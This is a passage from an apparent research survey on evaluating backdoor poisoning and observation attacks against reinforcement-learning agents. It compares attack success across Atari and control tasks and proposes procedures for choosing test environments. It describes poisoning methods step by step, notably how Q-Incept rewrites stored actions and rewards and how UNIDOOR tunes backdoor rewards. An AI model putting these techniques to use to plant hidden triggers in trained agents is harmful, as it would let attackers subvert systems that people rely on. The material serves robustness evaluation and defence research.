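| Qu and colleagues, 2019 | Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders | None | "Representative" games of varying difficulty |
| Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022 | BankHeist, Freeway, Pong, RoadRunner | Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels | None given with the list |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2024 (SleeperNets) | Breakout, Q\*bert | Car Racing, Highway Merge, Safety Car, Bitcoin trading | Atari to check earlier results, the others because the Atari agents were so easy to poison |
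| Rathbun and colleagues, 2025 (Q-Incept) | Breakout, Frogger, Pacman, Q\*bert | CAGE-2, Highway Merge, Safety Car | Atari as a standard baseline, the others for variety |
| *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, 2026 (Daze) | Breakout, Frogger, Pacman, Q\*bert | Three MuJoCo tasks, two robot tasks | Atari to test the attack on agents with a short list of actions |

Pong and Q\*bert each appear in five of the eight papers, Breakout in four and Seaquest in three. Together the papers use 13 of about 60 Atari games.

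The choice also depends on the type of attack. All five papers that use Pong study changes to observations. The three backdoor papers all use Breakout and Q\*bert, and none uses Pong or Seaquest. They come from the same research group, so their shared use of Breakout is not independent evidence for choosing it. Breakout and Q\*bert are the only games that the observation-attack and backdoor papers share, which limits comparisons between the two types of attack.

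### Why the same games recur

The four most frequently used games all come from the first DQN paper, in which Mnih and colleagues tested Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Qu and colleagues used the same games except Enduro.

The cost of training limits how many games researchers use. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimated that training Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, once on each of 57 games takes 13,680 hours of GPU time, which costs between $10,670 and $35,759 at cloud prices. Of the 17 algorithms they found listed with results on all 57 games, 16 came from Google or DeepMind.

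Poisoning experiments take especially large amounts of compute because every attack requires its own training run. The SleeperNets comparison covered six tasks, three attacks, at least two reward settings and three seeds, which makes at least 108 poisoned runs. The same design on 57 games would require at least 1,026.

Using familiar games also lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Rathbun and colleagues included Breakout and Q\*bert in the SleeperNets paper to check the published results for TrojDRL and BadRL. Wu and Vorobeychik could take their scores for ordinary DQN agents from an earlier paper only because they tested the same games. Atari also remains common in reinforcement learning generally. For example, *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) uses twelve Atari games to test a way of shrinking an agent's memory of past play.

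Finally, researchers tend to choose games for which well-trained victim agents are available. Qu and colleagues downloaded trained agents from a public collection, and *PolicyGuard* also started from agents in public repositories. Researchers who train their own victims may not get good ones. Huang and colleagues trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm and kept up to three that came within 80% of the best score. Only one agent qualified for Seaquest with the A3C algorithm.

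Researchers sometimes have to drop a game. For *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) needed expert agents for other networks to imitate. They started from a recommended set of five games but could not train an expert that played Double Dunk much better than chance. They replaced Double Dunk with four games drawn at random, after excluding Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards are extremely rare.

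Discarding games that the victim agent hasn't learned to play well is reasonable, because an agent that plays at random has no skill for an attack to destroy. But this selection favours games that have frequent rewards and are easy for standard algorithms to learn, so the results may not hold for agents trained on harder tasks.

### How Atari-5 selects five games

The recommended set was Atari-5. Aitchison and colleagues wanted a few games whose scores would predict an algorithm's median score over all 57. They proceeded as follows:

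1. **Collect published scores.** They found 116 algorithms and kept the 62 with scores on at least 40 games.
2. **Put the scores on one scale.** A score x becomes Z = 100 × (x − random score) / (human score − random score), so random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 100.
3. **Compress the scale.** They replaced Z with φ(Z) = log₁₀(1 + max(0, Z)), because even the rescaled scores differed between games by orders of magnitude.
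4. **Compute the target.** For each algorithm, this is the median of Z over the games, compressed in the same way.
5. **Fit a formula for one set of five games.** Linear regression finds the weights c₁ to c₅ that best predict the target:

   φ(median) ≈ c₁·φ(Z₁) + c₂·φ(Z₂) + … + c₅·φ(Z₅)

6. **Measure the error on algorithms left out of the fit.** They divided the algorithms into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each group.
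7. **Repeat for every set of five games.** There are roughly four million sets, and the search took about an hour on a 12-core machine.

For example, suppose random play scores 2 points in a game, a person scores 30 and an agent scores 352. Then Z = 100 × 350 / 28 = 1,250, and φ(Z) is about 3.1.

The set with the lowest error was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the compressed median that each formula explains.

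| Games | R² | Approximate error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 (Atari-5 and five more) | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven original DQN games | 0.756 | 38.9% |

A single well-chosen game predicts the median score better than the seven DQN games together, but Pong alone predicts almost nothing. Aitchison and colleagues think this is because most algorithms reach Pong's low maximum score, so two algorithms can tie at 21 points there and differ enormously in other games.

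They also tried Atari-5 on four algorithms from a later paper. It underestimated the median scores by 12.6% to 26.0% and swapped the order of two algorithms, but that paper's main conclusion would have been the same. Because all the errors were underestimates, they recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

No subset of games can reveal every difference between algorithms or between attacks. If two algorithms or two attacks score the same on the chosen games and differ only on a game that was left out, any score based on the subset must be equal for both.

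### Atari-5 does not predict vulnerability

Aitchison and colleagues chose the Atari-5 games using only scores from ordinary play, so Atari-5 predicts how well an algorithm plays, not how easily an attacker can make its agents fail. Alien and Ms. Pacman, for instance, have the most closely correlated scores of any two games in the data, but a backdoor might not work equally well in both.

A game that is poor for predicting scores can still suit an attack test. In Pong, nearly all good victims start at the maximum score of 21, and an attack can lower their score to −21, so an evaluator can easily see the damage and compare it across victims.

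Wu and Vorobeychik used Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, the same games on which Oikarinen and colleagues had tested their RADIAL agents. None of the four is in Atari-5. BankHeist appears only in a second set that Aitchison and colleagues suggest for validation, and Freeway belongs to a group of games with hard-to-find rewards whose scores Atari-5 predicts badly. Atari-5 therefore provides no evidence that the four games are a representative test of robustness, though this doesn't show that they are a poor one.

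A similar method could select games that predict vulnerability, but it would need different data. Each row would be one attack on one type of victim with a fixed budget, such as FGSM against DQN at ε = 0.001. Each column would be a game, and each cell would give the share of the victim's skill that the attack destroyed:

damage share = (return without attack − return under attack) / (return without attack − return of random play)

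If a Pong agent falls from 21 to −10 and random play scores −20.7, the damage share is 31 / 41.7, or 74%. The regression would then use the damage shares for a few games to predict the median over all games. The median is safer than the mean, which one extreme game can distort. According to *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), Double DQN's average lead over DQN was about 37% with Video Pinball and 19% without it.

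For backdoors, each cell could instead hold the attack success rate minus the rate for an unpoisoned agent. This would need a separate table, because the games that best predict damage from observation attacks may not best predict backdoor success.

The table would need rows for many attacks. With only five, a formula with five weights could usually fit the data perfectly, whichever five games it used. With a dozen, a search through the four million sets of five games would still probably find some that fit well by chance. Atari-5 used results from 62 algorithms. Testing 60 poisoning attacks on 57 games with three seeds each would take 10,260 training runs. Observation attacks would need much less compute, because they can all use the same trained victims.

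The results in the eight papers listed earlier can't fill this table because they cover only 13 games and were obtained with different budgets. None of the papers used data of this kind to choose its games.

### A procedure for choosing

Without such data, an evaluator can choose environments that differ in ways likely to affect an attack. Four properties are a reasonable start:

- **Number of actions.** Atari games have between 3 and 18. An agent that acts at random takes the target action a third of the time in the first case and about 6% of the time in the second.
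- **Rewards.** Frequent rewards give the agent quick feedback on its mistakes. The range of rewards also limits what a poisoning attacker can add without standing out.
- **Early termination.** In some tasks a wrong move can end the episode, while in others the agent can always recover.
- **Type of observation.** An attacker can spread a change over thousands of pixels, but a simulated robot may observe fewer than twenty numbers.

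A game may have fewer distinct actions than its action count suggests. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three different effects: up, down and nothing. If an attack targets one version of "up" and the agent chooses the other, the attack counts as a failure even though it had the intended effect. An observation attack that only switches the agent between the two versions counts as a success without affecting the game. Evaluators should merge duplicate actions before counting successes.

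The procedure has six steps:

1. Define two levels for each property, such as few and many actions.
2. Choose environments that cover both levels of every property. As far as possible, also cover every combination of levels for each pair of properties. If all the games with rare rewards also had few actions and image observations, the evaluator couldn't tell which of the three made an attack fail.
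3. Include one game that many earlier papers used, so that readers can compare results.
4. Avoid near-duplicates. Aitchison and colleagues found that scores in games of the same genre often move together, so a second maze game may add little.
5. Develop and tune the attack on other games. Aitchison and colleagues recommend a separate set for tuning learning algorithms, and the same precaution stops an attacker from fitting the attack to the test.
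6. Write down the environments, target actions and replacement games before running any attack on them.

Replacing a game is fair if the reason has nothing to do with the attack. Tuyls and colleagues dropped Double Dunk because they couldn't train an expert on it, so the change didn't bias their results. Dropping a game after an attack fails on it would inflate the average success rate. Choosing games at random also prevents this, provided the evaluator publishes the method and the list in advance. *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* notes that one paper tested 42 games and described them as a random selection only in its latest version, a claim readers can't check.

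### An example with six environments

The following set would suit an evaluator who can afford six environments.

| Environment | Actions | Rewards | Can mistakes end the episode early? | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Few (6) | Frequent | Yes | Image |
| Seaquest | Many (18) | Frequent | Yes | Image |
| Freeway | Few (3) | Rare | No | Image |
| Half Cheetah | Many (6 continuous controls) | Frequent | No | Numbers |
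| Lava Crossing | Few (7) | Rare | Yes | Numbers |
| Highway Merge | Few (5) | Frequent | Yes | Numbers |

In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken only knocks it back, and the game ends when time runs out. Lava Crossing is a small grid environment from the MiniGrid collection. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the episode ends if it steps into lava.

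Q\*bert is a good choice of familiar game because it appears in papers on both observation attacks and backdoors. It is also the only one of the 13 Atari games in those papers that belongs to Atari-5. Breakout would be a weaker choice because Rathbun and colleagues found it the easiest of their seven environments to poison.

Four properties with two levels each give 24 pairwise combinations of levels, and the set covers all of them except many actions with rare rewards. Montezuma's Revenge would fill the gap, but training a competent victim on it is difficult. The evaluator should report the gap instead of adding a victim that can barely play.

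The first five environments already cover the 23 combinations. Highway Merge adds a driving task, and on these four properties it differs from Q\*bert only in the type of observation. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so if an attack works in only one of them, the observation type is just one possible explanation.

Some attacks will need adjustments to work in certain games. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* left Q-Incept out of its MuJoCo comparison because the attack has to pick the best action from a list. An evaluator could allow three settings for each of Half Cheetah's six controls, which gives 3⁶ = 729 actions, and should then use this version for every attack. In Lava Crossing, the observation consists of codes for the contents of each square, so a small numerical change has no meaning, and the perturbation budget should instead be the number of squares the attacker may change.

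The set is also weak for studying reward poisoning, because Half Cheetah is its only environment that normally gives negative rewards. Replacing Seaquest with Boxing would help, since a Boxing agent loses a point whenever the opponent lands a punch. Like Seaquest, Boxing has 18 actions, and a knockout can end the match early. An evaluator who keeps Seaquest but can't train a good agent for it can use BankHeist instead, which has the same levels on all four properties.

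### Settings that change a game but not its name

Two papers that report results for Q\*bert can have tested different tasks if their settings differed. Aitchison and colleagues found that Rainbow's median score was 147 in one paper and 223 in their own data, and they suspect that different settings were part of the reason.

**Repeated actions.** With the sticky actions described earlier, the game may repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. A report should state the probability of a repeat and whether the attack success rate is based on the chosen action or the executed one.

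**Random actions during testing.** Researchers often make DQN agents take some random actions in the final test, 5% in early papers and 0.1% in a later one. This share changes a backdoor's measured success rate even when the backdoor is equally strong. If an agent with six actions always obeys the trigger except on those random steps, its measured success rate is 95.8% (95% + 5%/6) at the first setting and 99.9% at the second.

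Most agents skip frames, choosing an action only on every fourth one. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for Space Invaders, because the lasers blink and the agent would otherwise have missed them. A later version of DQN kept the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames. A white trigger drawn on one of those frames would remain visible after this step, but a black one on a bright background would disappear. Evaluators should state whether they add the trigger before or after this processing.

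Instead of clipping rewards to −1, 0 or 1, one can replace each reward r with sign(r) × log(1 + |r|), which turns a reward of 100 into about 4.6. In a game with rewards of 100, an attacker limited to the natural range can therefore use rewards more than four times as large as under clipping.

**Starting positions and time limits.** Some evaluations begin with up to 30 frames in which the agent does nothing, and others start from positions that a human player reached. Early DQN evaluations stopped after five minutes of play (18,000 frames, or 4,500 decisions). The algorithms in the Atari-5 data had up to 108,000 frames, and the Go-Explore algorithm had 400,000. Aitchison and colleagues explain that in Demon Attack, a shooting game, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive. A good agent can also score more points under a longer limit, so the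 same attack can cause a larger drop in score.

Many Atari cartridges contain several versions of a game, called modes, and the ALE can load them. In one mode of Breakout, the bricks are invisible until the ball hits one. The missing-tile trigger that Vyas and colleagues used would be useless in that mode.

Before attacking, the evaluator can check all of these settings by comparing the victim's score in the familiar game, Q\*bert, with the unattacked score in the paper whose results they want to use. A large difference suggests that the settings or the victim's skill don't match, and the evaluator should rerun the earlier attack instead of copying its published figures.

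## How the difficulty of the task changes attack success

Researchers often use task difficulty to predict which environments will resist an attack, but their results disagree. Some report that attacks fail on harder tasks, while others report that harder tasks make agents more vulnerable. The results disagree partly because "difficult" can refer to at least six properties.

| Meaning of "difficult" | How to measure it | Example |
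|---|---|---|
| Hard to play well | Training steps needed to reach a good score | Montezuma's Revenge |
| Costly single mistakes | Average action cost of the target action | Frogger, where one wrong move can kill the frog |
| Many actions | Number of actions with different effects | Seaquest, with 18 inputs |
| Sparse or bounded rewards | Share of steps that pay a reward, and the highest and lowest reward | Freeway (sparse), Highway Merge (never negative) |
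| Early termination | Share of mistakes that end the episode | Highway Merge, where a crash ends it |
| Little spare capacity | Size of the smallest network that still plays well | Any task where halving the network lowers the score |

A task that agents learn quickly can still be difficult to attack. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues trained their Highway Merge agents for only 100,000 steps, compared with 15 million for Breakout, yet Highway Merge was one of the two environments where their attacks did worst.

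### Seven environments with limited rewards

The Q-Incept experiments are the widest comparison of backdoor attacks across tasks with rewards kept in their natural range. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds. Each cell shows the result at the higher poisoning rate, then at the lower one.

| Environment | Target action | β | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
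| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% / 0.05% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.1 |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% / 0.05% | 100 / 100 | 87.0 / 84.0 | 54.0 / 53.4 |
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100 / 100 | 55.6 / 20.0 | 22.5 / 15.4 |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100 / 60.1 | 11.3 / 42.7 | 13.5 / 48.9 |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% / 0.1% | 100 / 89.5 | 0.0 / 45.9 | 4.4 / 44.0 |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% / 0.5% | 93.2 / 30.6 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.0 |
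| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% / 7.5% | 61.6 / 53.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 3.3 |

Q-Incept, SleeperNets and TrojDRL all reached at least 99% attack success in Breakout, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL stayed below 6% in CAGE-2 and Highway Merge. In CAGE-2, a larger budget β helped only Q-Incept, which reached 100% at β = 1.5%, while the other two were still below 6% at 2%. The agent's benign return in CAGE-2 was no better under the two attacks that failed. At β = 1%, it was −45.5 with Q-Incept, −50.2 with SleeperNets and −53.1 with TrojDRL, with standard deviations of about 8.

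Rathbun and colleagues attribute the differences in attack success mainly to how much the action the attacker teaches harms the agent's performance. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, so "do nothing" is easy to teach. The robot in Safety Car accelerates weakly, so one step of acceleration changes little. In Frogger, a badly timed move down can make the agent fail the task at once.

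For Highway Merge, they name three factors: the rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't impose a penalty; the agents finish learning very quickly; and a crash ends the episode. They are less sure about CAGE-2, but they suspect it matters that there are many actions and that doing nothing is never a good choice. They did not measure action costs, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The same target action can hurt an agent's performance much more in one environment than in another. When the target was "do nothing", TrojDRL's success at the higher poisoning rates was 99.3% in Breakout, 13.5% in Pacman and 5.6% in CAGE-2.

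### Why a costly action is hard to teach

Rathbun and colleagues illustrate the obstacle with a tiny environment. At the start, the agent has two actions. The target action ends the episode and pays nothing. The other action leads to a state called "Prosper", which pays 1 at every later step, so its discounted return is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

Natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for the target action when the trigger is present. The agent prefers this action only if 1 > γ / (1 − γ), which means γ < 0.5. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the target action is worth 1 and the other action is worth 99.

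Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as the stronger version of TrojDRL does, doesn't change these values. It only makes the agent experience the same bad outcome more often.

The example generalises. Suppose rewards must lie between L and U, and the attacker pays U for the target action and L for every other action. The target action wins if

(future return after the best other action) − (future return after the target action) < U − L

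If both actions normally give the same immediate reward, the left side is the action cost. An evaluator can then compare this cost with the width of the reward range. If the cost is larger, an attack that changes only the triggered step's reward cannot make the target action the best choice.

By this rule, sparse rewards can make an agent easier to poison. In Lava Crossing, the agent's only reward is for reaching the goal and is at most 1, so no mistake can lose it more than that. An attacker who can give the agent a reward of 1 for obeying the trigger can therefore make obeying worth at least as much as reaching the goal.

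The rule may also explain the odd result in the table that SleeperNets and TrojDRL did worse at the higher poisoning rate in Frogger and Pacman. If the target action is still a bad choice after the attacker adds the largest permitted reward, the agent may learn this more reliably from more poisoned examples. Rathbun and colleagues report the drop but don't test this explanation.

The SleeperNets paper, by Rathbun and colleagues, uses two environments to show how fixed rewards of +c and −c fail. In one environment the agent ignores the trigger, and in the other its normal play suffers.

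In the first, the target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action costs c immediately but leads to a state where the agent earns c at every later step. Disobeying is therefore worth

−c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + cγ / (1 − γ)

This exceeds c whenever γ > 2/3. The paper gives a threshold of 1/2 because it does not discount the first later reward. Raising c doesn't help, because both sides increase in proportion.

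In the second environment, a fast route and a slow route lead to a finish that pays c. The slow route is one step longer, and on each step along the way the trigger appears with probability β and lets the agent earn a bonus of c. The two routes are worth

fast: γβc + γ²c  and  slow: γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

When γ > 1 − β, the slow route is better, so the agent learns to take it even when no trigger is present. With γ = 0.99, this happens only if β is above 1%, so the problem should matter mostly at high poisoning rates.

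**How Q-Incept gets around the cost.** SleeperNets solves both problems, but often needs rewards outside the natural range. Q-Incept stays within that range by rewriting stored actions:

1. The attacker trains a DQN on the agent's ordinary play to estimate the value of each action.
2. After an episode, they score each step by how much better or worse the chosen action was than the agent's usual behaviour.
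3. They add the trigger mostly to steps with extreme scores, good or bad.
4. On a good step, they replace the recorded action with the target action and record the highest natural reward.
5. On a bad step, they leave the action as it was. If it was not the target action, they record the lowest natural reward, so the agent associates disobedience with a bad outcome.
6. They adjust the reward of the preceding step to offset the change, as far as the natural range allows.

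In the tiny environment, the agent now treats the target action as having led to Prosper. The table compares the values at the start when the trigger is present.

| γ | Other action | Target action, only rewards changed | Target action, Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

Q-Incept always puts the target action ahead by 1, however much reward the agent would really lose by taking it. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this works in any environment if the attacker knows the true action values, but in practice the attacker has to estimate them.

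### Evidence for and against action cost

Some experiments test the explanation more directly. When Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept in CAGE-2 at β = 1% without replacing any actions, its success stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack. In most environments, the full attack replaced actions on about half of the poisoned steps, but in CAGE-2 the share rose to about 87% by the end of training. They take this as a sign that good and bad actions differed more in value in CAGE-2 than elsewhere.

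The SleeperNets paper provides another test by varying α, which sets how much of the future return the attacker cancels. If attacks fail because the target action reduces later rewards, raising α should help most where mistakes do the most harm. Breakout agents always followed the trigger, even with α = 0. In Car Racing, where a wrong turn can spin the car, success at c = 5 rose from 23.2% with α = 0 to 97.1% with α = 1. The game, target action and budget were the same, so this is good evidence that later consequences were the main obstacle in Car Racing.

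The same test had a different result in Highway Merge, where raising α from 0 to 1 at c = 5 increased success only from 28.5% to 33.5%, so action cost can't be the only obstacle there. The Q-Incept paper suggests another obstacle, that the attacker's value network has very little time to learn. When Rathbun and colleagues pretrained this network, average success rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Some of the apparent difficulty of Highway Merge therefore comes from its short training run.

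BadRL targets the situations where a wrong action does the most harm, and its weak results also fit this explanation. With c = 1, the version with a hand-made trigger reached 40.8% in Breakout and 15.1% in Q\*bert, compared with 98.5% and 88.2% for TrojDRL. The comparison is imperfect because BadRL was trained on a narrow set of situations but tested on all of them.

### Environments where reward poisoning cannot work cheaply

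Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* which environments let an attacker impose a whole target policy by changing rewards. They call an attack successful if the agent follows the target policy in nearly all episodes and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attack must also work on any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

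Their theory covers *linear* environments. A list of features φ(s, a) describes each combination of situation and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The probabilities of what happens next are also linear in the features. To test such an environment, the attacker looks for new reward weights that make a margin m as large as possible under three conditions:

- In every situation the target policy reaches, the target action's value exceeds that of every other action by at least m.
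- The reward for the target action stays the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the agent obeys.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The researchers prove that an attack that needs little tampering exists if and only if the largest possible m is above zero. Standard software can find this maximum when there are finitely many states and actions.

A one-step task with three actions shows how an environment can make some attacks impossible. Let "left" have features (1, 0), "right" (0, 1) and "stay" (½, ½). An action's reward is the sum of its features weighted by (0.2, 0.8), which gives 0.2 for left, 0.8 for right and 0.5 for stay. An attacker who can change only the weights can't make stay better than both other actions, because its reward is always the average of theirs. The same attacker can make left the best action by lowering the second weight to 0, which keeps left's reward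 at 0.2 but reduces stay's to 0.1 and right's to 0.

In an environment small enough for a lookup table, every combination of situation and action can have its own reward, so the features don't tie one reward to another. Limits on the size of the rewards can still block an attack. In 2022, Rangi and colleagues constructed an example of a small environment with a target policy that reward poisoning could not impose. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that this example is a special case of their theorem, in which the largest possible margin is −0.1.

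They also tried the test on Half Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, after training networks to find approximately linear descriptions of each task. The target policies were to run backwards, climb the opposite hill and hold the pendulum out sideways. The agent learned the target policy in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted that the environment was vulnerable, and failed to learn it in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted that the environment was robust.

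Different training runs produced different descriptions of the same task, some vulnerable to attack and others robust. Whether an attack can work therefore depends on the task, how the agent represents it, and which policy the attacker wants. The theory doesn't yet show whether a PPO agent playing Frogger can be poisoned, because a deep network changes its features as it learns and a backdoor has to change behaviour only when the trigger is present.

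### Tasks that need a different reward

An attack can also fail because its settings don't suit the task. *UNIDOOR* tested TrojDRL with a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six control tasks, and no single reward worked for all of them. Larger rewards generally made the backdoor stronger and normal performance worse.

UNIDOOR therefore adjusts the reward during training. The attacker waits until the agent has begun to learn its normal task, then raises the backdoor reward whenever attack success is below a target that rises over time. Once attack success has levelled off, the attacker narrows the range of rewards, choosing lower ones if normal play is suffering and higher ones if the backdoor is weakening. The method requires regular access to the agent's stored experience.

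The table compares this method with TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1. Each cell gives normal performance (a rescaled return), then attack success, both in percent.

| Task | Fixed reward | UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 100 / 54.7 | 99.3 / 88.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 99.2 / 41.0 | 96.0 / 91.3 |
| MountainCar | 82.6 / 81.0 | 99.0 / 72.6 |
| Hopper | 44.2 / 99.5 | 81.9 / 84.6 |
| WorldCom, a game for several agents (trained with DDPG) | 97.1 / 2.9 | 92.6 / 97.6 |

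The same fixed reward was too weak in Lunar Lander and so strong in Hopper that it ruined normal play. An evaluator who tested only the fixed reward might have concluded that WorldCom agents resist backdoors. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard to attack unless the evaluator has tuned the attack for that task. UNIDOOR can raise its rewards beyond the natural range, but if an owner enforces that range, tuning the reward alone cannot overcome an action cost that exceeds it.

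Continuous controls also make attacks harder because the agent may almost never try the target action. In these tests, an action counted as a success if it was within a distance of 0.05 of the target. With three controls that each range from −1 to 1, an agent choosing at random would come that close about once in 15,000 attempts. An attacker who only rewards the target action would have almost nothing to reward, so UNIDOOR also writes the target action into some of the stored steps.

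### Breakout against Seaquest

*Execute Order 66* compares an easy and a hard game using an attack that leaves rewards unchanged. The attacker picks one situation and a target action for it, then uses the victim's weights to calculate which change to the network would make that action more likely in that situation. The attacker then slightly alters training images so that ordinary training moves the network in the same direction.

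In Breakout, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 was enough to make agents take any of the four actions without lowering their score. Unpoisoned agents took all four about equally often in the targeted situation, which suggests that the choice of action hardly mattered there. In Seaquest, unpoisoned agents chose "up, right and fire" 71.9% of the time, and the attack usually needed changes of up to 8/255 to work decisively. The table gives averages over ten agents per target action, with a quarter of the training data poisoned. Unpoisoned agents scored 1,696.

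| Target action in Seaquest | Probability at 1/255 | Probability at 8/255 | Score at 1/255 | Score at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.4% | 92.5% | 1,126 | 948 |
| Down | 30.1% | 65.6% | 951 | 858 |
| Up and right | 76.3% | 88.0% | 1,979 | 2,139 |
| Down and left | 78.6% | 85.3% | 927 | 842 |

The gap between the games is smaller than the two values of ε suggest, since even the weaker attack succeeded more than 75% of the time for three of the four actions. The researchers also deliberately made Seaquest harder by choosing mostly target actions very unlike the one the agent preferred. They didn't do this in Breakout, so the comparison varies both the game and how much the target action differs from the preferred one.

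In Seaquest, "up and right" differs from the agent's preferred action only in not firing, so it was probably the least harmful target. It was no easier to induce than "left", but it was the only target that didn't lower the agent's score. In this experiment, the target's similarity to the preferred action seems to have affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden more than how often it worked.

The attacker's knowledge affected the attack's success more than the game did. When the researchers used a separate agent to calculate the changes to the training images, the attack failed completely in Breakout, even though they altered every image by up to 8/255.

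### When harder tasks favour the attacker

A StarCraft experiment suggests the opposite. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added neutral units to the battles in SMAC. These units take no direct part in the fight, but they share the map and can get in the way. They moved at random while the victims trained. The attacker then trained the neutral units to make the victims fail, for example by damaging or delaying them.

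Peng and colleagues compared three maps. In 8m, which they rated easy, eight marines face eight marines. In MMM, rated medium, two mixed teams fight each other, and in 6h_vs_8z, rated difficult, six units face eight. The adversary took a very long time to learn on 8m, learned faster on the other two maps, and learned most steadily on 6h_vs_8z. The researchers conclude that agents are more vulnerable on harder tasks.

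The finding about task difficulty mainly concerns how quickly the adversary learned. With the full method, victims won 8% of their battles on 8m and none on MMM, and on 6h_vs_8z the attack cut the win rate by 90%. The final results can therefore show little difference between maps.

A weaker version of the attack, which used an older way of rewarding the adversary, provides better support. It lowered the win rate by only 20% on 8m and 15% on MMM, but by 90% on 6h_vs_8z. But success did not rise steadily with difficulty, and there are only three maps. The maps also differ in the types and numbers of units, including the adversary's own.

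The backdoor results and the StarCraft results can both be right, because the attackers face different problems. A backdoor attacker has to make the agent learn a particular action, and the more reward that action loses, the more strongly the agent's normal training discourages it. An attacker who targets an already trained agent only has to cause a mistake, and an outnumbered agent has little chance to recover from one.

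Action cost can therefore lower the success rate of a backdoor and raise the damage when it works. For one triggered step,

expected damage ≈ probability of the target action × action cost

Suppose a backdoor always works in a game where the target action loses the agent 0.1 points, so its expected damage is 0.1. In another game, the backdoor works only 5% of the time but the action loses the agent 20 points, so the expected damage is 1. An attacker would do ten times as much damage in the second game, even though its lower ASR makes it look far safer.

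Adding actions can also make one attack harder and another easier. A backdoor needs one particular action, which an exploring agent tries less often when it has more options. An observation attack that only aims to lower the return can use any harmful action, and a larger action set may contain more of them. But when mistakes greatly reduce the return, the agent may prefer the right action more strongly, and the attacker may then need a larger change to the observation. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect for each kind of attack.

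### Spare capacity

Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors, have argued that spare capacity makes a backdoor harder to detect. A network with more parameters than its task requires can learn a response to the trigger using parameters it hardly uses in normal play, so its normal behaviour changes little. On this view, a harder task leaves less spare capacity, and planting a backdoor is more likely to cause a visible loss of skill.

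A single backdoor probably needs little of the agent's capacity. *UNIDOOR* argues that linking a trigger to an action is usually simpler than the main task because it requires no planning and involves few situations and actions. UNIDOOR therefore delays the attack, because the agent might otherwise learn the backdoor first and neglect the main task.

Several backdoors should need more of the agent's capacity than one. UNIDOOR's average attack success fell from 85.0% with one backdoor to 67.7% with several. In CartPole it remained at about 98%, but in WorldCom with DDPG it fell from 97.6% to 4.9%. Limited capacity could explain this pattern, but so could conflicts between the backdoors during training.

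The capacity argument is hard to test by comparing scores. On Seaquest, agents with the same type of network scored half as much as normal with one target action and 26% more than normal with another, a difference that capacity can't explain. To test the argument, an evaluator would have to vary the size of the network while keeping the game and the target action the same.

### What else differs between the games

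Rathbun and colleagues chose β separately for each environment, looking for rates at which the attacks worked without disrupting normal play. They also used different target actions and training lengths across environments. The table compares the conditions at the higher of the two rates. The last numerical column is β times the number of training steps.

| Environment | Training steps | β | Poisoned steps, at most | Trigger |
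|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 15 million | 0.1% | 15,000 | Checkerboard patch |
| Safety Car | 3 million | 0.1% | 3,000 | Extra input |
| Q\*bert | 15 million | 0.3% | 45,000 | Checkerboard patch |
| Pacman | 40 million | 0.3% | 120,000 | Checkerboard patch |
| Frogger | 10 million | 0.3% | 30,000 | Checkerboard patch |
| CAGE-2 | 5 million | 1% | 50,000 | Extra input |
| Highway Merge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Checkerboard patch |

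Highway Merge had a poisoning rate a hundred times Breakout's but fewer poisoned steps. The number of poisoned steps alone doesn't explain the results either, since Q-Incept reached 100% attack success in Safety Car with 3,000. Many conditions changed together across the seven environments, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

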